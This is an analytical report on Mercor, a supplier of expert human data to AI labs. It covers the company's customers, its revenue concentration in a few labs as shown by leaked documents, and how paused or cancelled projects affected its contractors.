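# Mercor's customers and its dependence on a few AI developers

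## What Mercor sells and which AI developers are known to buy it

Mercor is a private company in San Francisco that recruits professionals such as doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers as contractors and sells their work to companies that build artificial intelligence. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in January 2023. Its first business, matching software developers in India with American start-ups, was unrelated to training models. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, the first client paid $500 a week for a developer and Mercor kept roughly 30%.

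Mercor reached the AI labs through another supplier. AI labs, which range from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to much younger firms, build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products like ChatGPT. *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile by Mercor investor Felicis, describes an early deal with Scale AI, a data-labelling company that already worked with the labs, to hire more than 1,000 engineers for lab projects. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor's founders decided to work with the labs directly. Mercor has since grown very quickly. In November 2026 it announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, notes that some of that money bought shares from employees and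 that Mercor has not said how much.

### From order to delivery

An AI model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. That writing includes plenty of medicine, but learning from it does not alone make the model reliable at diagnosing patients. Post-training, the training that follows, is meant to make the model useful and reliable at tasks. Much of this work depends on human data, which consists of examples, ratings, grading criteria and tests that people produce to train or evaluate AI models.

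In TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody says that the organisations that already do the work have little wish to help the labs get data on it. A bank such as Goldman Sachs, in his example, may not like the idea of models that can automate what it charges for, so the labs hire former employees who know how the work is done.

Mercor posts a listing for the job and screens applicants. Each candidate has a video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI voice agent, which draws on the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions. According to *AI Interview*, a Mercor help page for applicants, the software transcribes the interview and evaluates the candidate for that listing. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass carries over to compatible roles, so a physician who has shown competence in diagnosis does not have to prove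 it again for the next project. Selected candidates must pass identity and background checks, complete tax forms and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can log hours. Many projects cap weekly paid hours, and the project team can change the cap.

The contractors' work depends on what the lab orders. In the simplest case, a physician reads several answers from the lab's model to the same question and ranks them. The lab uses many such rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then uses those predictions to train the first model. The physician may instead write a complete answer for the first model to imitate.

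A growing part of the work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or program uses to grade a model's answer to a task. For a diagnosis, the criteria might include naming the most likely condition, ordering the right test and not missing a dangerous alternative. About 100 experts helped develop Mercor's own benchmark, APEX. Its first version had 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, each of which would take a professional between one and eight hours, and the rubrics averaged 29 criteria per task. Much of a rubric's appeal to a lab is that it gives credit for a partly correct answer and that another AI model can apply it to thousands of attempts without further help from the expert who wrote it.

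Contractors and engineers may build reinforcement learning environments for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. An environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model practises tasks and software scores it automatically. Contrary Research gives the example of a mock help desk with tickets, customer histories and rules for passing on a difficult case. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025) summarises Foody's view that labs can now train a model to do well on almost any test once the test exists, so the shortage is of good tests. Foody has a commercial interest in this view, but it does explain why Mercor sells evaluation and training together, since the same task and rubric can serve for either.

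Other contractors check the work before the lab relies on it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects, who look for signs that a contractor has used a chatbot to do the job, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI work, two of whom had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the company's contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. The rule also matters commercially, because a lab can get chatbot output far more cheaply than contractors' work.

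### What customers pay and what Mercor keeps

Mercor bills the lab a higher hourly rate than it pays the contractor. Contrary Research reports average pay of $85 an hour in October 2025 and a mark-up of about 35% in February 2024. If both figures still held, the lab would pay about $115 an hour and Mercor would keep about $30. Advertised pay has risen for some specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, but it does not tie that rate to Mercor.

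Three measures recur in reports about the company, and they are easy to confuse.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay Mercor before it pays the contractors, which in the example is the whole $115. Foody confirmed that Mercor reports revenue this way in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* (Temkin, 2025). He said that audit firms recommend the practice and that Mercor's competitors Surge AI and Scale AI follow it.

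Gross margin is the share of gross revenue left after the direct cost of the work, which is mostly contractors' pay. The $30 that Mercor keeps is a 35% mark-up on the contractor's wage but only 26% of the lab's bill, so its margin is smaller than its mark-up. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of gross revenue. That would leave Mercor 30–40% for its other costs and any profit.

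An annualized run rate is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody announced that Mercor's had passed $2 billion in June 2026, which means customers paid it about $167 million that month. By Sacra's estimate, contractors would have received between $100 million and $117 million of this. The run rate does not show whether the next eleven months will resemble June, which is a serious limitation for a business that works project by project.

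### The named customers

Mercor seldom names its customers in its own announcements. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the latest funding round, Foody (2026) mentioned frontier labs (those with the most advanced models), big tech, developers of open models, makers of applications and the Fortune 500, but named no buyers. Customers' names come from Mercor's claims to reporters and investors, journalists, contractors and, in one case, a customer's spokesman.

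Mercor's best-known claim about its customers dates from 24 June 2025, when Foody told the technology show TBPN that the company worked with six of the "Magnificent Seven", the stock-market nickname for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. He did not name the six. Mercor's web page *Frontier data for frontier AI* makes the same claim and adds the "top 5 AI labs", also without naming them.

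Temkin reported in TechCrunch in September 2025 that Mercor claimed to provide contractors to five top AI labs (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and to Tesla and Nvidia. Without OpenAI, these companies are the Magnificent Seven minus Apple, so this is very probably the list that Foody had in mind. Temkin attributes the customer list only to the company's claims, and cites a Mercor marketing document she had seen for the funding talks. Her five labs do not include Anthropic, but Contrary Research, reporting much the same boast as of July 2025, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the customers. Evidently "top five" is used loosely, so it is not enough to identify any particular customer.

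What Mercor tells potential investors about its customers deserves more weight than a slogan on its website, because misleading investors carries a much greater legal risk. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor had told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two newer labs, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which develops open-source models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, says the fundraising material also listed the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi.

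Most customers say little about their work with Mercor, but Meta is an exception. Bindley (2026) reported in April, in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, that a Meta spokesman had confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach there. This shows that Meta had been working with Mercor, and it is about the firmest evidence available on any customer. Anthropic declined to comment for the same article, and OpenAI did not respond. The evidence for OpenAI comes from the testimony of Cox's contractors.

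*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither reporter explains how they know. Such lists may rest on separate inquiries, or they may all come from Mercor, in which case several reports are no stronger evidence than one.

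| Customer | Who says so | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin) and to investors (The Information); contractors (Cox) | Sept 2025; July 2026; Sept 2026 | Among the top customers in July 2026; contractors described the work in September |
| Anthropic | Reporters (Nolan); Mercor, to investors (The Information) | April 2026; July 2026 | Among the top customers in July 2026 |
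| Google DeepMind | Mercor, to reporters, as "Google" (Temkin), and to investors (The Information) | Sept 2025; July 2026 | Among the top customers in July 2026 |
| Meta | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin); Meta's spokesman (Bindley) | Sept 2025; April 2026 | Paused in April 2026; had not resumed by July (茄子) |
| Amazon | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin) | Sept 2025 | Unknown since then |
| Microsoft | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin) | Sept 2025 | Unknown since then |
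| Nvidia | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin) | Sept 2025 | Invested in Mercor in November 2026 (Foody); current purchases unknown |
| Tesla | Mercor, to reporters (Temkin) | Sept 2025 | Unknown since then |
| Reflection AI | Mercor, to investors (The Information) | July 2026 | Customer in July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mercor, to investors (The Information) | July 2026 | Customer in July 2026 |

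The evidence that OpenAI and Meta buy from Mercor is good, and the evidence for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is fairly good. For Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla, the only evidence is one claim by Mercor, now more than a year old. Nvidia has invested in Mercor, but that does not show that it is a customer. Chinese developers may also become customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and look for clients there, including Chinese model developers.

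### Why the list stays uncertain

Mercor's contractors sign an agreement that protects the client's confidential information, and Mercor asks even applicants not to share anything confidential about projects or clients. The labs have an understandable motive for secrecy, because a competitor that learned of an order for several thousand rubrics in tax law could infer a lot about what the next model is supposed to do.

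Projects run under code names. Meta's was Musen, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, though Cox does not say which supplier hired them. Managers commonly refer only to "the client", so a contractor may spend weeks improving a model without learning whose it is. Contractors who find out are usually not free to tell a reporter, and Cox's sources spoke only on condition of anonymity.

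A contractor who knows whose model they are working on may still not know who pays Mercor. The early engineers worked on projects for frontier labs, but Mercor's deal was with Scale AI. A company could also correctly be listed as a Mercor customer without having bought any training data, because Mercor began as a recruiter and has placed permanent staff for a fee.

Most importantly, the list of customers doesn't show the size of each account. Musen employed some 5,000 people at its peak, but a company that ran a trial with a dozen lawyers would be listed in the same way. Temkin's sources said in September 2025 that an outsized share of Mercor's revenue came from a subset of its well-known customers, including OpenAI. In documents that The Information saw, makers of foundation models account for about 91% of revenue in the first half of 2026, but the documents don't divide that share among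 the labs.

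## What leaked financial documents show about revenue concentration

The documents behind the 91% figure, which The Information described in July 2026, also give Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of the year as $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. Two Chinese accounts of the same reporting add gross margins and forecasts. 茄子 published one in July, and 周 (2026) gave a longer one in September, in *揭秘Mercor*. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but both rely on The Information, so their agreement shows little more than that the figures were copied correctly. The figures are unaudited, and Mercor used at least some of them to attract investors.

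### Revenue over six months and in June

Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 was 70% more than its revenue for all of 2025, which was $361 million ($614 million divided by 1.7). 茄子 describes the 70% as year-on-year growth, but that would put revenue in the first half of 2025 alone at $361 million, or $60 million a month. Contrary Research gives an annual run rate of $450 million in October 2025, which is less than $38 million a month. Growth from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 must therefore have been far more than 70%.

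The half-year total of $614 million also helps in judging the $2 billion run rate that Foody announced for June. That rate implies revenue of $167 million for June alone, which leaves an average of about $89 million for each of the previous five months. Sacra estimates that the run rate was $760 million at the end of 2025, or $63 million a month. If revenue had grown from there to June's level by the same percentage every month, the half-year total would have been about $690 million, some $80 million more than the documents show.

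Growth may have been slow in the spring, when Meta paused its work, and very fast at the end, or June may have been an exceptional month. No accounting rule defines a run rate, so a company also has some freedom in choosing which figure to multiply. Mercor has not published the monthly figures that would settle the matter.

Mercor's contractor payments provide a rough check on the half-year total. According to 周, Mercor disclosed in May 2026 that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. In the documents, contractors receive about two-thirds of gross revenue, and two-thirds of $614 million over 26 weeks is just under $16 million a week. The two figures fit well, though both come from Mercor. At June's revenue level, the weekly payments would have been about $26 million.

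| Measure | Amount | Per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue, 2025 | $361 million | $30 million | Calculated from The Information's figures |
| Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | $102 million | Documents seen by The Information |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $760 million | $63 million | Sacra's estimate |
| Run rate, June 2026 | $2 billion | $167 million | Foody's announcement |
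| Run rate, end of 2026 | $2.8 billion | $233 million | Mercor's forecast to investors (茄子) |
| Run rate, end of October 2026 | $3 billion | $250 million | Sacra's estimate |

If Sacra's October estimate is right, Mercor passed its own year-end forecast two months early.

### What Mercor keeps from each sale

Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company told investors to expect 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Assuming contractors' pay is the only direct cost, customers paid about $137 for every $100 that went to contractors in 2025, and about $149 in the second quarter of 2026. They would pay about $185 in 2027 and $227 in 2030.

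A supplier with a few very large customers usually has to worry that they will force down its prices. Mercor's margin rose to 33% while the labs were providing nearly all its revenue, so they do not seem to have succeeded. This evidence is weak, because the margin would also have risen if Mercor had paid contractors less or sold more of its better-priced work.

The later forecasts are harder to accept. At a 56% margin, a customer would pay $227 for $100 of a lawyer's time, which gives it a strong reason to hire the lawyer directly. To reach that margin, Mercor would probably have to sell products whose cost does not rise with contractors' hours, such as a training environment that several customers can use. Mercor's website already offers "off-the-shelf data", which it can in principle sell more than once. 茄子 attributes the expected improvement to scale and a changing mix of business, but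 does not say how much each would contribute.

At a 33% margin, Mercor's gross profit, the revenue left after direct costs, would have been about $203 million for the half-year. Foody wrote in his November 2026 announcement that the company spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. Mercor has not said whether it counts inference as a direct cost. If it doesn't, both inference and salaries come out of the $203 million.

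### What the 91% leaves out

Listed American companies must disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but Mercor is private, so this rule does not apply to it. The published figures do not show whether OpenAI provides, for example, 15% or 50% of Mercor's revenue.

The number of labs in the category is also uncertain. The Information names five, while TBPN's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025), a digest of an interview with Foody, describes revenue as concentrated among roughly a dozen large AI labs.

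It is also unclear whether Mercor counts Nvidia among the makers of foundation models. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, but it also develops open-source models, and The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* describes Mercor as helping it do so. 周 calls Nvidia an important customer. This is much better evidence that Nvidia buys from Mercor than the 2025 marketing claim. If Mercor groups Nvidia with its other customers, the true share of revenue from companies that build foundation models is above 91%. Nvidia is now also an investor in Mercor, so its purchases are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would spend.

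The labs bought about $559 million of work in the half-year, and all other customers bought about $55 million. Mercor's loss if one lab left would depend on how the $559 million is divided among the labs. The table below is only an illustration that applies the 33% margin to three invented splits.

| Assumed split of the labs' $559 million | Half-year gross revenue lost if one lab leaves | Gross profit lost |
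|---|---|---|
| Twelve labs buy equal amounts | $47 million | $15 million |
| Five labs buy equal amounts | $112 million | $37 million |
| One lab buys half, and that lab leaves | $279 million | $92 million |

If Mercor had five equal customers, each would provide about 18% of its total revenue. Losing one would hurt, but Mercor could replace the revenue within months at its 2026 growth rates. Losing a customer that accounted for half of the labs' total spending would remove almost half of Mercor's gross profit. Equal shares are unlikely, because Temkin's sources said in 2025 that a few customers, including OpenAI, accounted for an outsized share. Contrary Research, which did not use the documents, similarly concludes that a spending cut by even one client could materially affect revenue.

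The gap between the two columns of losses is mostly contractors' pay. In the case of five equal labs, Mercor would lose $112 million of revenue but would also stop paying contractors about $75 million. That saving protects the company, because contractors' pay is its largest cost. The other $37 million would have helped to cover salaries, research and most other overheads, which would remain. For comparison, Contrary Research puts Mercor's profit for the first half of 2025 at $6 million, when the company was far smaller. Mercor has not published a profit for 2026.

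Assuming that Mercor takes a 33% cut from every customer is a simplification. Contrary Research suggests that the cut may vary with the client and the kind of work. Large labs may well have negotiated lower rates than small customers. If so, losing a large lab would reduce gross profit by less than the table shows.

### The forecast that the labs' share will fall

In its fundraising material, Mercor forecasts that it will depend less on the labs that make foundation models. It expects AI start-ups and large companies together to bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and the labs' share to fall below a third by 2030. According to 周, Mercor expects total gross revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with 57% of it from the "Fortune 2000".

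In the first half of 2026, the labs spent about $10 with Mercor for every dollar that all its other customers spent. Closing that gap by 2028 would be very difficult. If the labs' spending stayed flat, the other customers would have to spend about ten times as much as they do now to match it. If the labs' spending doubled, they would have to spend about twenty times as much. For the labs to fall to a third of Mercor's revenue, the others would have to spend twice as much as the labs, or about twenty times what they spend now even if the labs' spending stayed flat.

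Mercor expects its revenue from the labs to grow too. A third of $69 billion is $23 billion, about 20 times what the labs would spend with Mercor in 2026 if the second half of the year matched the first. On the same basis, revenue from all other customers would rise from $110 million to $46 billion, more than 400 times as much. Over a little more than four years, revenue from the labs would have to double every year and revenue from other customers would have to quadruple. The labs' share would fall, but Mercor would lose far more revenue if they stopped buying than it would today.

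The forecast implies that large companies would spend about $39 billion a year, which is 57 per cent of $69 billion. If all 2,000 of them became customers, they would have to spend an average of nearly $20 million each. If 500 did, the average would be about $79 million. In the first half of 2026, all of Mercor's customers outside the labs spent a total of $55 million.

Contrary Research cites an estimate that the whole data-labelling industry will be worth $17.1 billion in 2030, a quarter of the $69 billion that Mercor alone expects to sell. Contrary Research acknowledges that the estimate, which starts from $3.8 billion in 2024, may be much too low. Even so, Mercor could not reach $69 billion by taking business from other labelling companies. It would need money that companies now spend on staff, consultants or software.

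Mercor's past growth is the best reason to take the forecast seriously. In a column published with its report on the documents, The Information put the company's gross revenue two years earlier at $10 million, and it had since grown to $614 million in six months. But that growth came from selling to a handful of companies that could each take on thousands of contractors for a single project, and few banks or insurers will place orders of that size.

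In his case for the new business, Foody argues that companies can start from a capable open model and train it "with a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". If so, more companies will be able to afford the work, but each will need less of it. Riley reports that Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each enterprise customer, measuring models against that company's own standards. This requires new work for every sale, which makes it harder to grow quickly through many smaller customers and even harder to earn a 56% margin.

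### Evidence of new customers

The fundraising material names Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, the investment manager Blue Owl, and Citi, one of the largest American banks, so Mercor has evidently begun to sell outside AI. How much these companies spend is not public. Their spending is at most part of the $55 million that covers all customers that do not make foundation models, including AI start-ups.

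Foody gave no amounts for the groups of customers he listed in November 2026. Developers of open models are AI labs, and most big tech companies build foundation models, so growth in those two groups might not reduce the 91%. Only sales to application makers and the Fortune 500 would clearly count as diversification.

Mercor has published no later figure for the labs' share, and Sacra's October estimate does not break down revenue by type of customer. In a report on the November funding round, Riley writes that most of Mercor's work so far has been for frontier labs. Riley also quotes Jai Das, who expects companies to buy more as open models improve. Das's firm, Sapphire Ventures, invested in the round and stands to gain if he is right.

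Customers other than the labs would have to spend $50 million a month to bring the labs' share down to 80% of Sacra's estimated $250 million in monthly revenue. Their spending averaged about $9 million a month in the first half of the year. A fivefold increase by October is conceivable for a company growing this fast, but Mercor was looking for investors at the time and had good reason to publicise such a result.

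Mercor was already planning to diversify in October 2025. In an interview summarised by TBPN, it was betting that every major company would need agents trained for its own work. Eight months later, the labs still provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue. Without a figure for 2025, it is unclear whether their share had begun to fall.

The Information reported that Mercor was planning an office in Asia. If the office led to large sales to Chinese model developers, Mercor would depend less on OpenAI, Anthropic or any other single customer. But it would still depend as much on AI labs as a group, so a general cut in their spending on human data would hurt it just as badly.

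## What happened to contractors when customers' projects stopped

When a lab stops buying, Mercor loses revenue and stops paying the contractors on the project, often without warning. The two best-documented cases involve Meta. In November 2025 a Meta project with thousands of contractors ended, and Mercor offered them similar work at lower pay. In April 2026 Meta paused all its work with Mercor.

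### Musen and Nova

Musen was a project to train Meta's models on short videos. Five contractors told Forbes (2025) that they reviewed video and audio from Reels, Facebook and Instagram's short-video service, so that models could learn to identify people and products. They earned $21 an hour, while Mercor's average was $95, according to Foody. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that more than 5,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Mercor said in October 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors, so about a sixth of them may have worked on Musen at one point.

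Contractors told Forbes that in the last few weeks Mercor had at times paused the project and cut the hours it had promised. But managers had told them in October to expect work until at least December, and one contractor recalled managers stressing how happy the client was.

Musen ended on 11 November, according to Ngo (2025) in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, though reports disagree about the exact day. Mercor emailed the contractors that the project was ending because of "project scope changes", and they lost access to the Slack workspace where they had received instructions and talked to one another. Within hours, Mercor invited them to apply for a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, a 24% pay cut.

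A contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". Two others who received the offer thought the work looked similar. "Lindsay", an illustrator in her fifties who had turned to Mercor after losing most of her usual work, said the same in The Verge's feature *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026). She found thousands of people in Nova's Slack workspace, with no team leads, no support channel and no way to message one another privately.

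Mercor said in its email that Nova would have steadier work and higher caps on weekly hours, and that it had chosen the $16 rate to "offer greater earning stability". A contractor who worked 30 hours a week on Musen earned $630 and would need more than 39 hours on Nova to earn as much. A higher cap might allow those hours but would not guarantee enough tasks to fill them.

The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that contractors there already on the project could continue at $16. Minimum-wage laws generally protect employees and not independent contractors, so whether Mercor could lawfully pay this rate depends on whether it correctly classified these people as contractors.

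Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate", but declined to identify the error. A spokesperson said Mercor tells contractors throughout that the work is temporary and project-based, and Foody made a similar point to Forbes. Meta declined to comment. Mercor's statement may well be true, but it does not address the complaint, because managers can tell people that a job will last until the end of the year even if the contract describes it as temporary, and people plan around what their managers tell them.

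The reporting does not establish whether Meta or Mercor decided to end Musen, or which of them set the new rate. Meta may have demanded a lower price, or Mercor may have wanted to keep more of the existing one. Neither company has published what Meta paid, but if Musen earned Mercor's average 2025 margin of 27%, Meta was paying about $29 an hour. Mercor's margin would have risen to about 44% if Meta had kept paying $29 for Nova, while Meta's price would have fallen to about $22 if Mercor had kept its margin at 27%.

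If the tasks really were the same, Meta still wanted the work, so Musen is a poor example of Mercor losing a customer. It better shows how easily contractors' pay can fall when a project ends and restarts under another name. Another contractor told Business Insider that Mercor had closed an earlier project and replaced it with a similar one paying $10 an hour less.

### Meta's pause in April 2026

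In late March 2026, attackers broke into Mercor's systems using tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. They may have obtained data that would reveal how several labs train their models. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to two sources cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026).

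Contractors on Meta projects could not log hours, and so could not earn anything from those projects, unless the work resumed. One of these projects, Chordus, taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. Mercor told contractors there had been a security incident, but not exactly why their projects had stopped. A project lead on Chordus wrote only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

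Mercor had also cited "project scope changes" on Musen, but the phrase is poor evidence of why any project ended. It would ordinarily suggest that the customer wanted something different, yet a manager on Chordus talked about scope when the customer had stopped work because of a security breach.

Contractors now depended on Mercor to find them other projects. WIRED saw internal conversations in which staff were trying to do this, but did not report how many people the pause affected or how many found new work. An indefinite pause is in some ways harder to plan for than a cancellation, because contractors may miss the restart if they take another job but may never be called back if they wait.

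Meta is the only customer known to have stopped its projects with Mercor. OpenAI kept its current projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. A spokesperson told WIRED that the breach did not affect OpenAI users' data. Less is known about the other labs. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists Anthropic among the labs investigating but says it had made no public comment, and describes Google as "understood to be assessing" the damage.

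If Mercor lost one customer to a rival supplier, only that customer's projects would close, but a breach at Mercor gives every lab a reason to leave at the same time. If OpenAI had followed Meta, far more contractors would have been looking for new projects, and Mercor would have had fewer to offer.

Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July 2026, according to 茄子, and no later report has emerged. By then, Mercor's growth had more than made up for the lost business. The contractors may not have recovered as well, because a new order for tax lawyers or physicians brings Mercor revenue but provides no work for someone who used to check chatbots' sources.

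### A project cancelled within days

Unlike people on Musen and Chordus, "Katya", a former freelance journalist in Dzieza's article, did not know which customer's project had stopped. She had moved into content marketing, found that AI was already doing much of the work, and passed Mercor's automated interview when she urgently needed money. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for an unnamed customer. She enjoyed it and the pay was good.

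Two days after Katya started, the work stopped. A few days later, a supervisor announced the project was cancelled. She had been counting on the income to save for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

Mercor's next offer came several days later, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after that. Katya accepted at once and worked until she could not stay awake. On this project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. She began to interrupt meals when she heard a Slack alert. Mercor did not pay for the time she spent waiting, so her paid hours would greatly understate how much of her week the job took up.

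A third project was almost identical to Katya's first, except that she also had to find prompts the model could not handle. She had the same time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Katya's main project had been paused for weeks when Mercor invited her to Nova. She declined and applied to a coffee shop, mainly for the predictable hours. Then she got a phone alert that one of her projects had resumed.

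Katya never learned who the client was, so her experience cannot be attributed to any particular lab. It is also unclear whether the client or Mercor cancelled her first project.

### How the risk reaches contractors

Some of these interruptions come from the way labs develop models. In an example Dzieza gives, a lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a supplier such as Mercor. The supplier recruits chemists, who work until they have produced a first batch. The chemists then wait while the lab trains on the data and looks at the results.

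The lab may then want a different kind of task. If the new task takes longer than the supplier assumed in its quote, the supplier has to cut the chemists' pay, hurry them or accept a smaller margin. The lab may also decide that it needs only organic chemists, that it has enough data or that another supplier is cheaper. Any of these decisions can make sense for the lab and still leave hundreds of people without work that week.

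Mercor often cannot promise its contractors more certainty because it has little itself. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that labs give suppliers little information, sometimes because they are still comparing offers. A purchase can fall through after the supplier has trained a thousand people. The uncertainty is harder on contractors, though, because Mercor can end their hours as soon as a customer cancels an order, and it does not owe them paid leave or unemployment benefits.

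When a customer cancels an order, contractors lose about two-thirds of its value in pay and Mercor loses the rest. Mercor can spread its loss across its remaining projects, but a contractor may have no other project. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein treats Mercor's reliance on a few labs as a risk to its business, but cancellations affect contractors first.

The arrangement helps Mercor both win orders and survive losing them. Since idle contractors cost it almost nothing, it can approve far more people than it currently needs and start a large project quickly. A customer that wants a thousand specialists this month and none the next would find it very expensive to employ them itself. The surplus of contractors also makes them compete for tasks, as happened on Katya's project.

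This flexibility has a drawback for Mercor, because contractors who are waiting for work sign up with competitors such as Handshake and Micro1. Those with the rarest skills are probably the easiest to lose. But switching does not necessarily protect contractors, because the new supplier may depend on the same customers. According to Dzieza, only about half a dozen AI companies buy this kind of data in bulk. Other employers of data workers, including Scale AI, were also making cuts when Musen ended.

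Confidentiality makes it even harder for contractors to move to other work, because someone who has spent a year writing good rubrics for a leading lab usually cannot say so. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that this keeps pay down because people cannot use their experience to ask for more.

The courts could shift more of the loss from contractors to Mercor. Dzieza counted three class actions against the company in the six months to March 2026. In all three, the plaintiffs argue that Mercor controls contractors so closely that they are really employees. One piece of evidence is the software Mercor has contractors install, which tracks their computer activity and can lead to deductions from their pay. If the plaintiffs won, Mercor could owe benefits and overtime, and keeping thousands of people on call would cost more. Mercor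 says many complaints come from workers who expected a full-time job when they had accepted project work that could "extend, pause, or end at any time".

### How common such losses are

Mercor's own description of the work leaves little doubt that projects stop without notice, but the contractors' accounts don show how often. Forbes spoke to five people and Business Insider to several, and some of them may be the same people. Dzieza interviewed more than 30, but they worked for a number of data companies and most used pseudonyms. People who have lost income are also more likely to contact a reporter than people who did a month's well-paid work and moved on, though Dzieza did find some who were earning well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

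Similar complaints predate Musen. An anonymous reviewer wrote in Glassdoor's *Poor communication with contract workers* (March 2025) that a Mercor project planned for three to six weeks had paused after about one week, with no word on whether it would resume. A single unverified review is weak evidence, but this one closely matches what Katya described a year later.

No public figures show how many projects customers have cancelled, how many contractors lost work or how much income they lost. Mercor presumably has most of this data. It could report what share of projects end early and how long contractors wait for the next one, which would show whether Katya's experience was typical.

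Total pay gives only a rough idea of how much work is available to contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times feature, reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $930 per contractor over a seven-day week, or 11 hours' work at the October 2025 average rate of $85 an hour. Many may have other jobs and want no more than 11 hours, but others may be waiting for the next Slack alert, and the average does not distinguish between them.

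## Whether the human-data business will last

Mercor could lose business if a lab took its orders to a rival, did the work itself, bought less between training projects, or replaced human graders with software. In July 2026, Mercor's chief product officer, Osvald Nitski, appeared on an investor's podcast. The topics listed for the episode, 20VC's *Mercor CPO on Revenue Concentration from Frontier Labs* (2026), included whether Mercor can escape its dependence on a handful of labs. In his November announcement, Foody argued that demand will grow because, as models become more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". Foody has an interest in saying so, but people who buy and build training data support part of his case.

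### Rivals and in-house teams

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and their start-up suppliers for work published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They list Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as data companies that now sell reinforcement learning environments. These companies recruit from overlapping pools of contractors, so a lab that is unhappy with one can try another.

One founder said the main thing such companies offer is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Another said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. That weakens the case for Mercor, which advertises a network of more than five million experts, because a rival with a much smaller network and better managers could serve a lab just as well. The contractors who found no team leads on Nova give little reason to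 think that management is Mercor's strength.

A lab that recruits its own experts keeps its plans secret and avoids paying the supplier's margin. If it spends $200 million a year through Mercor at a 33% margin, Mercor keeps $66 million, which would pay for many recruiters and project managers. For a customer that spends $2 million, the same margin is $660,000, which is hardly worth the trouble of recruiting in-house. The labs that Mercor depends on most therefore have the strongest reason to replace it.

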